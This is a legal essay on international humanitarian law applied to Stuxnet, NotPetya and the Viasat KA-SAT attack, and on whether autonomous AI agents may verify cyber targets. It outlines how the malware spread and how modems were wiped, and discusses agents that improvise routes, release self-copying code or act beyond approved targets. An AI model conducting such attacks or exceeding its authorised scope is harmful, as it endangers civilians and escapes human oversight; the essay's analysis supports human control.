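By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The infected machines had internet addresses in more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers.

Each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From the samples it collected, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The 12,000 infections were spread across 1,800 network domains.

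Langner attributes Stuxnet's escape from Natanz to contractors. A contractor who worked at Natanz might connect an infected laptop to the network of another client, such as a cement plant. Other contractors there would carry the worm to their own clients, and remote connections between company networks would take it across continents. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let the worm jump from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop, because the infected controllers held only the payload and not the part that copied the worm.

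Kaminska and colleagues think Stuxnet very probably spread outside Natanz unintentionally. Langner argues that the attackers clearly expected and accepted the spread, since infected computers sent their names and addresses back to the attackers' servers. Both may be right, because the attackers could have foreseen the spread without wanting it. Either way, anyone who infects travelling contractors should expect them to visit other clients.

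### Whether infection without damage is harm

Symantec calls the additional infections "collateral damage". Engineers may use the phrase for any unintended side effect, but its legal meaning is narrower. Kaminska and colleagues note that the energy company Chevron found Stuxnet on its systems but suffered no damage. A dormant file on a working computer seems closer to the inconvenience that the Tallinn experts excluded than to damage. The wider reading of "attack" makes little difference here, because these computers kept working. Stuxnet also fits almost exactly the German Government's view that malware may spread widely if it damages only a military target.

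However, owners of infected computers had to find and remove the worm, and its designers could not have tested it on every kind of computer it might reach. Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011) noted that the spread to civilian control systems worldwide might lead some to question whether the attackers had respected the principle of distinction.

The most convincing position is that infection creates a risk but is not damage in itself, and that the duty of constant care obliges an attacker to keep that risk small. Stuxnet does less well by that standard. Kaminska and colleagues note that the attackers most likely could have deleted the worm from computers that were not targets, and chose not to. The attackers may have needed some of those computers to reach Natanz, but it is hard to believe they needed one on another continent.

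Clarke worries about a different kind of harm, that other people will reuse the worm. Anyone who finds a copy can take it apart and adapt it, so the attackers gave away a sophisticated weapon. Planners could have foreseen that somebody would study the code, but they could hardly have estimated who would reuse it or against whom. This harm would therefore be difficult to include in a proportionality assessment.

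### Whether it would have been lawful in a war

Roscini argues that Stuxnet would have counted as an attack if Iran had been in an armed conflict with the states responsible, because its real object was the centrifuges it damaged rather than the Siemens software. Even states that require physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, such as Israel and Denmark, would then have had to apply the full rules on targeting.

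There is a fairly strong case that Stuxnet would have met those rules. People had studied the target closely, the code did not deliver its payload elsewhere, and no physical harm to civilians is known. Clarke said the worm felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. Kaminska and colleagues conclude that its design was discriminating, but they judge it by a standard they propose for operations outside armed conflict. IHL would also require Natanz to be a military objective.

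It is not obvious that the enrichment plant was a military objective, because such a plant can make fuel for reactors as well as material for bombs. Roscini writes that a potential future advantage is not enough to make an object a military objective. Delaying a bomb that Iran might build years later looks like a future advantage, unless the attacker could show that the plant was already contributing to Iran's military action. Uncertainty about how many centrifuges broke matters less, because the law requires only that the attacker reasonably expect the advantage.

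A more basic objection is that IHL probably did not apply. No armed conflict was generally recognised, and Opinio Juris described "significant hurdles" to finding one. According to The Washington Times (2013), the Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force but disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an "armed attack". The UN Charter uses that term for force that entitles a state to defend itself, and it means something different from "attack" in IHL. Some lawyers hold that any use of armed force between states, however brief, starts an armed conflict. On their view, the damage at Natanz could have been enough for IHL to apply, but states did not generally treat it that way.

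The public record also lacks much of what a lawyer would need. Kaminska and colleagues are right that outsiders can take malware apart and see whether its designers tried to limit the damage. But the code doesn't show what the planners knew about the plant's purpose, or what harm they expected to the people working there. Most of that evidence is presumably classified.

Finally, the worm could not detect a change in the target's legal status. Suppose that, during a war, Iran had placed Natanz under international control and used it only to make fuel for a civilian reactor. The controllers, motors and speeds could have stayed the same, and the worm would then have kept breaking centrifuges. The early version monitored plant readings and waited for unusual conditions before attacking, but those readings concerned the enrichment process, not who was using the uranium or why.

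Roscini says that, for this reason, the time between identifying a target and attacking it must be reasonably short. Symantec found that the first infection came quickly, between 12 hours and 28 days after a version of Stuxnet was completed. But a version completed in June 2009 could keep infecting machines until June 2012, long after the intelligence behind it had gone out of date.

### From a fixed description to an agent

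Fixed conditions suited Natanz because its equipment was rare, changed slowly and was well known to the attackers. The rented server that runs an army's delivery schedules alongside a clinic's appointments is much harder to describe this way, because the army's compartment may use the same software as thousands of civilian customers and the hosting company may move it to another machine overnight. A very precise description of the compartment may no longer fit the next day, while a looser one may also fit the clinic.

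An agent that chooses its own route may cause harm before it reaches its target. Stuxnet used a small set of copying methods, so its designers could test in advance what it would do to the computers it passed through. An agent may change settings or switch off a service on a machine nobody expected it to reach, and this could harm civilians before the agent gets to any check on the final target. Developers can build fixed conditions into the tools an agent uses as well as into its final action. Someone must still decide whether a machine that meets those conditions is a military objective, and lawyers disagree about whether software may make that decision.

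The attackers could write a reliable description of Natanz only because they had a source inside the plant and, it seems, months to prepare. Autonomous agents are attractive partly because they can start without either, but a force that uses an agent to save preparation time may have no verified target description to give it.

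## NotPetya and Viasat: harm that spread beyond the target

Stuxnet is not known to have damaged anything outside Natanz. Two later operations did far more harm to bystanders. In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies and hospitals around the world. In February 2022, an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian soldiers shared with households and businesses across Europe. Western governments blame Russia for both operations, and Russia denies it.

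### How NotPetya spread

The attackers started with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many organisations in Ukraine use to file taxes. It was one of only two programs approved for companies working with the government (Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, 2023). The attackers broke into the supplier's systems and hid a backdoor in the program's updates. On 27 June 2017 they used the backdoor to deliver NotPetya.

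After that the malware spread automatically, using login details from infected computers and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It didn't spread across the open internet, but it moved through an organisation's internal network and into any linked networks, including those of companies that had never used M.E.Doc. It displayed a ransom demand, but the encryption was irreversible, and no key is known to have existed.

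NotPetya entered the American drug company Merck through a server in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within ninety seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's ruling on Merck's insurance claim, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the country's largest oil producer, Rosneft. Kaminska and colleagues report that the Danish shipping company Maersk lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

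NotPetya also hit hospitals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost access to its most important systems for about a week, including those for surgery, radiology and cardiology. Staff could not access patient histories or laboratory records.

Estimates of NotPetya's total damage differ by a factor of ten. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp cite a White House figure of more than $10 billion, while The Moscow Times (2018) gave $900 million. The lower figure must be wrong if the Department of Justice is right that three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion. *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages* (Paganini, 2024) reports that Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, though the amount claimed may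 differ from the actual loss.

It is also unclear where most of the damage occurred. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the antivirus company ESET that 80 per cent of it was in Ukraine, whereas Kaminska and colleagues place most of it outside Ukraine. ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than financial losses.

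On 15 February 2018 the British and American governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* said the primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that the malware's "indiscriminate design" caused it to spread further. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Ukraine, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia also blamed Russia. Fortune (2018) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, categorically rejected the accusations. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for NotPetya and other operations, but no court has tried the charges.

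### How attackers cut off Viasat's customers

The American company Viasat sells internet access through a satellite called KA-SAT. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes an attack on this service early on 24 February 2022. First, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay online. The attackers had also broken into the network that Viasat's contractor used to manage the service. From there they sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. The modems could no longer connect, though the satellite was unharmed.

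Viasat said tens of thousands of modems had dropped off the network and it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The EU's cybersecurity agency counted at least 27,000 affected devices, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. After Viasat and American officials discussed the incident publicly in 2023, CyberScoop put the number at 40,000 to 45,000. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because some modems recovered through remote updates and didn't need to be replaced.

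Several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, and tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe, including Germany, Poland and France. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines, for several weeks in some cases. Thousands of customers were still offline in May.

The usual explanation is that the attackers wanted to disrupt Ukrainian military communications as the invasion began. The American and British governments gave that explanation when they and the EU attributed the operation to Russia on 10 May 2022. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. According to a Reuters report carried in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022), government contracts show that Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT. Viasat says the attack did not reach the government customers it managed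 directly, so these units had presumably bought the ordinary commercial service.

How much the operation helped the invasion is uncertain. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described "a really huge loss in communications" (Euronews, 2022). He later said, in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that he had meant the loss of a backup and that the main military channels had kept working. The Carnegie Endowment considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the outage hampered front-line units.

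### Whether the law of war covered them

Lawyers disagree about whether IHL applied to NotPetya. Kaminska and colleagues argue that it did not, because the operation fell below the threshold of a use of force between states. According to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, argued within weeks of the incident that IHL did apply if Russia was responsible, because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. They concluded that the operation was a war crime if it also qualified as an attack.

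Schmitt and Biller have the better argument. An operation's severity matters when lawyers ask whether it started a conflict, but this conflict had started three years earlier, and Kaminska and colleagues accept that NotPetya began in the context of it. States have been more cautious, and none formally declared NotPetya a breach of IHL, although their officials used its terms. Tom Bossert, then the US president's homeland security adviser, said that malware spreading "recklessly, without bounds" violated every standard of proportionality and discrimination.

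Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". Four specialists in international law told the court that "war" and "hostilities" mean armed force between rival states and that calling NotPetya war would be inconsistent with international law. Merck won, but the judges were interpreting an insurance contract, so their ruling does not settle what duties a military planner has to civilians during an existing war.

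The Viasat operation raises no such difficulty, since it came an hour before a full-scale invasion. But it is unclear whether disabling a modem is an "attack". Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that the modems had to go back to the factory. Viasat found no damage to any physical or electronic component and said that a factory reset would fully restore the modems. On France's view, the operation was an attack because somebody had to repair the modems. Israel's statement in the Cyber Law Toolkit says that physical damage is assessed on technical grounds, whatever the victim decides to do about the fault. Under that test, shipping 30,000 new modems would not make the operation an attack.

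The case for calling NotPetya an attack is stronger, even on the narrow view. Denmark counts foreseeable indirect effects, and anyone who releases malware that disables every computer it can reach should expect it to reach a hospital. The test is what the attackers should have expected, so the New Jersey court's finding of no evidence that NotPetya injured or killed anyone does not settle the question. Biller compared NotPetya to a bomb that is aimed at a hospital but misses.

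*Cyber Military Operations under International Humanitarian Law* (Hamdan, Al-Rai and Khater, 2026) goes further and proposes defining an attack by its effects, including lost capacity and indirect harm to civilians. This definition might change little for NotPetya. It would matter more for Viasat, where a service stopped but nobody is known to have been hurt.

### What the attackers could have known

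NotPetya's designers could not plausibly have been unaware that they would hit civilians, because M.E.Doc is a program for filing taxes and most organisations that use it are civilian. The attackers also had a way to tell those organisations apart. ESET (2017) found that the backdoor in M.E.Doc collected the identification number assigned to every organisation that does business in Ukraine, which would have let the attackers identify exactly who was using each copy.

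Kaminska and colleagues take this as evidence that the attackers meant to spread the malware widely. But the attackers could equally have used the numbers to select targets carefully. Either way, the numbers show that some verification was feasible, at least for the first organisations infected. The attackers also had time for it. Merck's investigation concluded that they had gained access to the supplier before 14 April and could retrieve reconnaissance information from infected companies before 27 June.

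A planner could have predicted that NotPetya would reach hospitals and foreign companies, though not Heritage Valley in particular. Multinational companies used M.E.Doc, and a multinational's office in Ukraine is normally connected to its offices elsewhere. The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 had also been a public warning, because that self-spreading program used the same Windows flaw to cause severe disruption. It would therefore be a poor defence for the attackers to say that they had kept the malware off the open internet and expected it to stay in Ukraine, although the infections in Russia make that believable.

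The Viasat attackers should have known that most of the people they cut off would be civilians, because they hit a part of the network that served consumers and the modems belonged to a residential brand. They should also have expected harm outside Ukraine, because the system they had broken into controlled modems across Europe and the Middle East.

The wind turbines are a harder case. The attackers could have foreseen that some modems would connect remote equipment, because satellite internet is useful in places without good cables, but the management network may not have shown which ones. Viasat sold its service wholesale and did not usually deal with the people who used it, though its distributors knew who they were. The attackers could therefore have controlled every modem without knowing whether a given one served a family, a turbine or an army unit.

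### Whether a narrower means existed

NotPetya's attackers could have used the backdoor against selected organisations and left out the automatic spread. Kaminska and colleagues point out that NotPetya, unlike Stuxnet, did not check for its target before doing damage. A narrower version would have caused less disruption, but under Rule 116 that counts against it only if the disruption offered a military advantage. Schmitt and Biller saw no evidence that hitting Ukraine's power companies or airports offered one, and thought that banks, media organisations and civilian healthcare networks would rarely be military objectives. If the attackers wanted to disrupt Ukrainian life in general, a narrower tool would not have sacrificed any lawful purpose.

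A narrower attack on Viasat might have achieved much the same result. The attackers wanted to cut off Ukrainian forces, and a household's modem in Germany contributed nothing to those forces. The modems they attacked were separate devices with separate users, so Rule 112 required them to strike only the military ones if they could. A lawyer for the attackers could argue that the whole service was a single military objective because the military used it alongside civilians, but that argument would be more persuasive if they had attacked the satellite or a ground station.

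It is not publicly known whether the Viasat attackers could have narrowed their attack. They sent commands to a large number of modems, which suggests they could have sent them to fewer. The flood of traffic came from modems inside Ukraine, so they may have been able to identify Ukrainian modems. Limiting the commands to that country would have spared the German turbines and tens of thousands of customers, with no obvious loss of military benefit. Targeting only army units within Ukraine would have been much harder because the attackers lacked the distributors' records.

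The attackers had other options. The flood of traffic interrupted the service without erasing anything, so a longer flood might have given the invading forces their advantage and let civilians reconnect sooner. The Carnegie Endowment credits ordinary radio jamming with giving Russian forces an edge in the battle for Kyiv, and jamming affects only a limited area. Neither option was certain to work at the moment of invasion, but the attackers had to consider both.

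### Incidental harm and inconvenience

Strictly speaking, harm is incidental only if the attacker was aiming at a military objective. If Schmitt and Biller are right that NotPetya's targets had no military value, the wrecked computers in Ukrainian banks were the result of attacking civilian objects, and no military advantage could justify the damage.

But if one of the targets was lawful, the computers at Merck and Maersk would count as damaged civilian property on the wider reading of "damage", since they stopped working and their owners had to rebuild or replace them. Late parcels and lost sales would not count by themselves. The $10 billion estimate indicates the scale of the disruption, but it cannot be used directly in a proportionality assessment because it does not separate ruined equipment from lost business.

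Heritage Valley's losses are the most serious in the published record. Surgeons who cannot see a patient's history or laboratory results may make a dangerous mistake, which is more serious than the inconvenience of a postponed routine appointment. A planner should have taken that danger into account, even though nobody was hurt.

For most of Viasat's customers outside Ukraine, the outage was a long inconvenience. Inside Ukraine, losing the internet during an invasion could have stopped people from finding a safe route or calling for help, and the attackers should have weighed that risk. Enercon's loss of remote monitoring and control of its wind turbines fell between these in severity. It did not itself damage the turbines, but it could have led to damage if a fault had gone unnoticed, and planners would have had to judge how likely that was.

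Cutting an army's communications as an invasion begins offers a concrete military advantage, which must be weighed against the civilian harm. Zhora's later statement that the main channels had survived does not change this, because proportionality depends on what the attackers reasonably expected. The Viasat operation may therefore have been proportionate but still unlawful if the attackers could have spared the modems outside Ukraine.

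### Whether the attackers could still have stopped

Biller said that nobody has control over self-replicating malware once it is loose, and the Merck figures support this. NotPetya infected 20,000 of the company's machines in five minutes. Even an attacker with a working off switch would have had little time to learn about the problem and decide what to do, so the last realistic opportunity to prevent the harm was before release.

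Viasat's attackers had more time to react, because the largest losses of modems came over about 45 minutes. Anyone watching from the management network could have noticed modems far from Ukraine going offline. If the attackers were still sending commands then, Rule 119 required them to stop once it was clear that the harm would be excessive. They could hardly have undone the commands already sent, because most of the modems could no longer receive new ones.

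Thinkst's *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack*, a summary of a talk by Viasat, reports that attempts to disrupt the network continued for many weeks. News of the German turbines had appeared within days of the first attack. If the same people were responsible for the later attempts, they carried on after learning that they had harmed civilians in countries outside the war.

### What an agent would have to know

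NotPetya destroyed data on computers it could access without checking who owned them. An agent could make the same mistake as it moves from one machine to the next. A working password and an open connection would let it reach another machine but would not show who owns it. Before acting on that machine, the agent would need to know which organisation runs it and whether the people who approved the attack had included that organisation. If it could not find out, it would have to leave the machine alone.

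The agent would also have to be unable to release code that copies itself, because the copies would not repeat the agent's checks. An agent told to cause as much disruption as possible in a short time might well choose such code. Developers can prevent this by building limits into the agent's tools.

Limits on spread would not have protected Viasat's customers, because the attackers already controlled the modems from one place and caused the harm by sending many of them the same destructive command. An agent in that position should not be able to send a command to a whole list of devices when it has verified only a few, or to erase a device when a temporary interruption would serve the same military purpose.

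Even a careful agent could not have learned from the modems alone which customers it was about to cut off. It might have found the modems' serial numbers and perhaps their locations, but the distributors had the customers' names. The operation's planners would have had to get those names beforehand, or decide without them whether the harm to everyone else on the network was acceptable.

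## Whether software may verify the target itself

Suppose the Viasat attackers had used an agent that obtained the distributors' customer lists. The agent could have matched each modem to a household, a wind farm or an army unit within minutes. An attacker may clearly use software to collect such facts, but lawyers disagree about whether software may also conclude from them that a particular modem is a military objective.

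### Whether the law requires human judgement

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and member of both Tallinn expert groups, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that the debate should start from whether a system can select and attack targets lawfully, rather than from how much control a person has over it, as most of it does. On this reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis but leaves open who or what carries it out. Jensen would hold attackers to the "best application possible" of the law, even if a machine provides it.

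Jensen points out that states have never agreed to require human control. Greece and Germany have supported such a requirement. Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was nothing "intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. He accepted that human control can help a force comply with the law, but saw it as a means to that end. The United Kingdom prefers to spread human control over a weapon's whole life, from development to use, and doubts that people can or should be directly involved in every detailed action.

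This is a good argument against a separate rule on human control. It is weaker against the ICRC's position that the existing rules already presuppose human judgement. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC argues that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, which includes determining whether an object is a military objective. They remain accountable for those determinations, though machines may do technical tasks and supply evidence. An agent could therefore sort the modems by customer, but a person would have to decide from its findings which ones the force could attack.

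The ICRC also wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention. The treaty would ban any whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, the ICRC says that opaque AI can leave the user without control over a weapon's effects, which makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and for a limited time. As far as feasible, a person would supervise them and be able to switch them off.

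The ICRC has not yet proposed the same limits for cyber tools. It asks states to consider whether existing law protects civilians well enough from increasingly autonomous cyber tools, and repeated the request in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (July 2026). If states did extend the limits to cyber operations, an agent would not be allowed to attack the rented server that runs an army's delivery schedules, because that server is military only because of how it is used. For the same reason, agents would not be allowed to target much of what armies do on commercial networks.

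States are not close to a treaty even on physical weapons. The ICRC (2026) regretted that a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed on 20 November 2026 to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Four days later, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). So Jensen's observation that states disagree is still accurate, although their failure to write a new treaty does not show how to interpret the existing one.

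### Which precautions might make an agent lawful

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), law professor Peter Margulies accepts the use of autonomous agents and asks what a state must do to use them responsibly. He mainly considers a state that must respond to an intrusion within seconds. Agents are fast enough for this, but a small change in their input can produce an arbitrary change in their output. They may also have learned from skewed data, and their users often cannot explain their results.

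Margulies proposes four kinds of precaution:

- **Reconnaissance.** The state maps an adversary's network before it needs to act. Where feasible, this makes some espionage a duty, including the use of decoy files that reveal who has broken in.
- **Coordination.** The agent relies on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor. Often a second system watches the first.
- **Repairs.** The state helps to fix the damage it has caused, for example by supplying a patch, including to countries that were not its target.
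- **Review.** Planners regularly examine how their agents have performed in the field.

Margulies thinks a state that takes these measures in wartime would comply with the rule on precautions. That conclusion seems too generous if an attacker treats the list of measures as complete. Reconnaissance helps with a target that people have already chosen, but not with a server the agent discovers during its run. A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two copies of one model read the same misleading machine name, both will probably misidentify the machine. A second system with its own list of hospital networks might catch the error.

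Repairs come after the attack, and reviews mainly help with later attacks. Margulies would let planners count less civilian harm in a proportionality assessment if they expect a patch. This is reasonable if the attacker has the patch ready and the victims can wait for it, but a hospital in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait.

Some lawyers take a stricter position based on due diligence, which requires a state to make every effort to prevent a harmful result but does not make it guarantee success. They do not rule out a cyber attack without human control in real time. But they would accept one only in very narrow circumstances, such as an attack that meets all of these conditions:

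- The attacker has chosen a specific military target in advance.
- Technical data make the target easy to identify.
- The target is completely disconnected from civilian infrastructure.
- Its surroundings are static and predictable.
- The attacker can be certain beforehand that no civilians or civilian objects are present or will suffer harmful effects.
- The software is not unpredictable, unreliable or unexplainable.
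- Somebody has validated the target before the attack starts.
- Any expected civilian harm does not outweigh the expected military advantage.
- The software suspends or aborts the attack in case of doubt.

The validation condition is much more important than the condition on civilian harm, which hardly matters once the attacker is certain there will be none. Validation means that people have verified the target before the software runs, so the software only has to recognise it, as Stuxnet did. Even this exception therefore does not let an agent decide for itself what is a military objective.

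The clinic's server fails several of the conditions, since it is a civilian system in a data centre where customers come and go. An isolated air defence network might meet them, but it is hard to reach, and if the agent has to cross other people's systems on the way, the assessment has to consider civilians again. It would also be hard to meet the condition on predictability with a language model that improvises its route.

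In all other cases, these lawyers want people to keep some control during the attack. AI that adapts needs more supervision than software that follows fixed instructions. Somebody must watch it continuously and be able to stop it in time. In a planned attack on a validated target, a person must be available to recheck the target if doubt arises and to update the proportionality assessment. If defensive software strikes back at an intruder, nobody has validated the target, so a person must keep control throughout.

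That last requirement conflicts with the main reason for using agents in defence, which is that people are too slow. The same lawyers accept that human control counts as a precaution only when it reduces the risk of harm. A person who cannot keep up with the agent does not reduce that risk, so the attacker has to find another effective check or refrain from attacking.

### Whether only people can "plan or decide"

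Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When governments negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, they argued about which ranks this phrase would cover. The Swiss delegation feared that it would burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to the high command, and Jensen records similar concerns from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. A large majority still wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make the decision.

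Jensen uses this history to show that the duties extend along the whole chain of command. The history also suggests that everyone involved assumed people would carry out those duties. Governments have since come close to saying so expressly. Antonio Coco, a law lecturer at the University of Essex, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that a draft treaty text on autonomous weapons places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines.

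Jensen's own argument relies on human responsibility too. Critics say nobody would be accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, and Jensen replies that the commanders who deploy it would be. Jensen also counts the weapon itself among those who carry out an attack and bear responsibility, which is hard to understand because no court can try a program. The better view is that only people can be "those who plan or decide".

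The people responsible for an attack do not necessarily have to check everything themselves. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target properly and does no legal analysis, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. Such attacks are common and can be lawful. But in this example, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the target. A target that an agent finds during its run may not have had such a review.

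Whether a person decided on an attack therefore depends partly on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander authorises an agent to disable an enemy's logistics network, and the agent disables forty servers. A person decided on the attack if the whole run counts as one, but the agent may have made most of the decisions if disabling each server counts as a separate attack. The treaty's definition of an attack does not settle which reading is correct.

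The verification duty requires planners to verify "the objectives to be attacked". A commander who has confirmed that all forty servers belong to the army has verified the objectives, even if the agent picks the order of attack. If the commander has approved only the description "logistics servers", the agent still has to decide which servers fit it. Jensen would allow this if the agent is good enough at it, but on the ICRC's view it would be unlawful however good the agent was.

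### Whether speed lowers the standard

Because the law requires only feasible precautions, an attacker might argue that a fast operation leaves no time for people to check the target. Scholars discussed this on 12 and 13 November 2025 at an online workshop organised by the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Klaudia Klonowska of Sciences Po reported on it in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). On a common interpretation of the law, fewer precautions are feasible in a faster operation, so it may sometimes be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without further checks. Participants also raised the concern that people would skip checks even when they had time, because they had come to trust the system.

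It matters who chose the timing. A defender whose computers are being wiped did not, and may have only seconds to respond. Margulies's answer suits this case well, because the defender completes much of the checking before the emergency, by doing reconnaissance and training its agent.

The duty to verify a target binds the planners of an attack as well as the operator. If an attacker prepares for a month and then releases an agent that acts in forty seconds, the agent's speed may excuse an operator who had no time to react, but it is a poor excuse for the planners, who had a month and chose a fast method. Choosing to use an agent is also a choice of means, so Rule 116 requires the planners to consider whether a slower method would put civilians at less risk.

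The military value of speed justifies a quick attack only on targets that somebody has already checked. An attacker can argue that the defender may fix the flaw tomorrow, or notice an agent that waits three hours for a lawyer. This argument deserves some weight because "feasible" includes military considerations. Telling the agent to leave unknown machines alone takes no time, though the attacker may miss some targets. The Tallinn experts accepted a similar loss for any attacker who lacks reliable information.

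The case for letting software verify a target is strongest when the target appears in the middle of a battle and will disappear in ten minutes. A person may not have time to examine it, so the agent's check could be the best one available. The force would still need good reason to trust that check.

According to the Lieber Institute's account of the workshop, commanders acting in good faith may struggle to tell whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI tool. Asking for more information may not help, because the available testing methods are limited. An enemy might also have sabotaged the tool without anyone noticing. The engineer who monitors the model may be no more certain than the commander.

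### Whether proportionality can be judged in advance

A commander can weigh the expected harm against the military advantage just before an attack and build the result into the software's instructions. Supporters of the due-diligence position see this as one way to compensate for the software's lack of judgement. This approach works best when the attacker knows the target and its surroundings and neither will change much.

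Estimating the harm is partly a technical task. Software could work out how many clinics use a server and how long they would be offline. The ICRC notes that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and that commanders treat the result as one of several sources of information.

Deciding whether that harm is excessive is harder to automate. Jensen quotes Professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn to apply terms that the law may have left vague on purpose. Such a system needs clearly labelled examples, and nobody can label attacks as "proportionate" that clearly. Jensen also cites Masahiro Kurosaki's opposing argument that the "reasonable military commander" standard is a product of history and does not tie the proportionality rule to human commanders. Kurosaki and Jensen see no legal obstacle to software applying the rule if it could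 do so adequately.

Even very capable software would need information about the attack's military value. Stopping deliveries for a week may be very valuable on the eve of an offensive, but almost worthless if the generals cancelled the offensive that morning. An agent with no connection to headquarters would not receive news of the cancellation, and a value the commander had written into its instructions would be out of date.

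A commander can sensibly set a limit in advance on the harm an attack may cause. The order might forbid any attack on a machine that a medical service also uses, or cap every interruption at six hours. The agent then has to establish facts but does not have to weigh lives against military advantage. The limit will rule out some attacks that would have been lawful, but this is reasonable when the agent acts without a person present. The order should also expire, and the agent should refer to a person any kind of harm the commander had not considered.

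A ceiling is of little use if the agent cannot stop when it reaches it. Jensen quotes two defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who point out that attackers have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult. The law tolerates weapons that nobody can recall after launch. But a catapult stone lands within seconds, while an agent may run for days as hospitals move their records and armies change their suppliers. Jensen says autonomous cyber systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether prompted from outside or by what they detect themselves, and does not use the catapult comparison to excuse them from this.

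### What a better machine would settle

If reliable tests showed that an agent misidentified targets half as often as a team of experienced analysts, on Jensen's view the agent could verify targets alone. An attacker who insisted on human approval and got worse results might even be failing to take a feasible precaution. The ICRC would still want a person to make the determination, using the agent's findings as evidence. No test can resolve this disagreement, because it concerns what the law allows people to delegate.

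The due-diligence position is in between. Better performance would resolve its concerns about reliability, but would not meet its requirement of certainty that no civilians are nearby.

If the agent makes more mistakes than the analysts, hardly anyone in this debate would let it verify targets alone. Jensen holds that states may neither develop nor use an autonomous system that cannot apply the required precautions, and accepted in 2020 that machines could not yet match human judgement. The important questions about such an agent are factual, such as how often it misidentifies a machine's owner and whether it detects when the evidence is weak. Agents have become far better at breaking into networks since 2020, but working out who depends on a network is a different skill.

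The dispute over opaque AI involves both law and fact. The ICRC says that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. Extensive testing might show that an agent is predictable enough even if nobody can explain its reasoning. The ICRC's proposed ban would still cover such an agent, because the user must also be able to understand and explain how the weapon works. Whether explainability should be a separate requirement is a legal question. One practical argument for it is that tests cover only the situations their designers anticipated, and an enemy will look for others.

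### Who answers for an agent's error

If an agent mistakes a clinic's server for an army's and erases it, the state that used the agent is the first to bear responsibility. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, which includes releasing an agent. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) makes clear that the state cannot avoid this responsibility by having its operators pose as independent hackers.

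The people who planned the attack breached the duty to take precautions if they left out a feasible check. The error alone does not prove that they did. Margulies observes that precautions also serve as evidence of due care. A state that recorded what it knew about the server, and why it believed the army was using it, would have a much better defence than one that kept only the agent's conclusion.

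It is harder to hold the commander criminally responsible. Most war crimes require intent, and a commander who honestly believed that the server was military did not intend to attack a clinic. Courts have disagreed on whether recklessness is enough, so a commander who knew that the agent often confused civilian and military servers would be at greater risk of conviction. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but that doctrine fits badly here because software cannot commit a crime.

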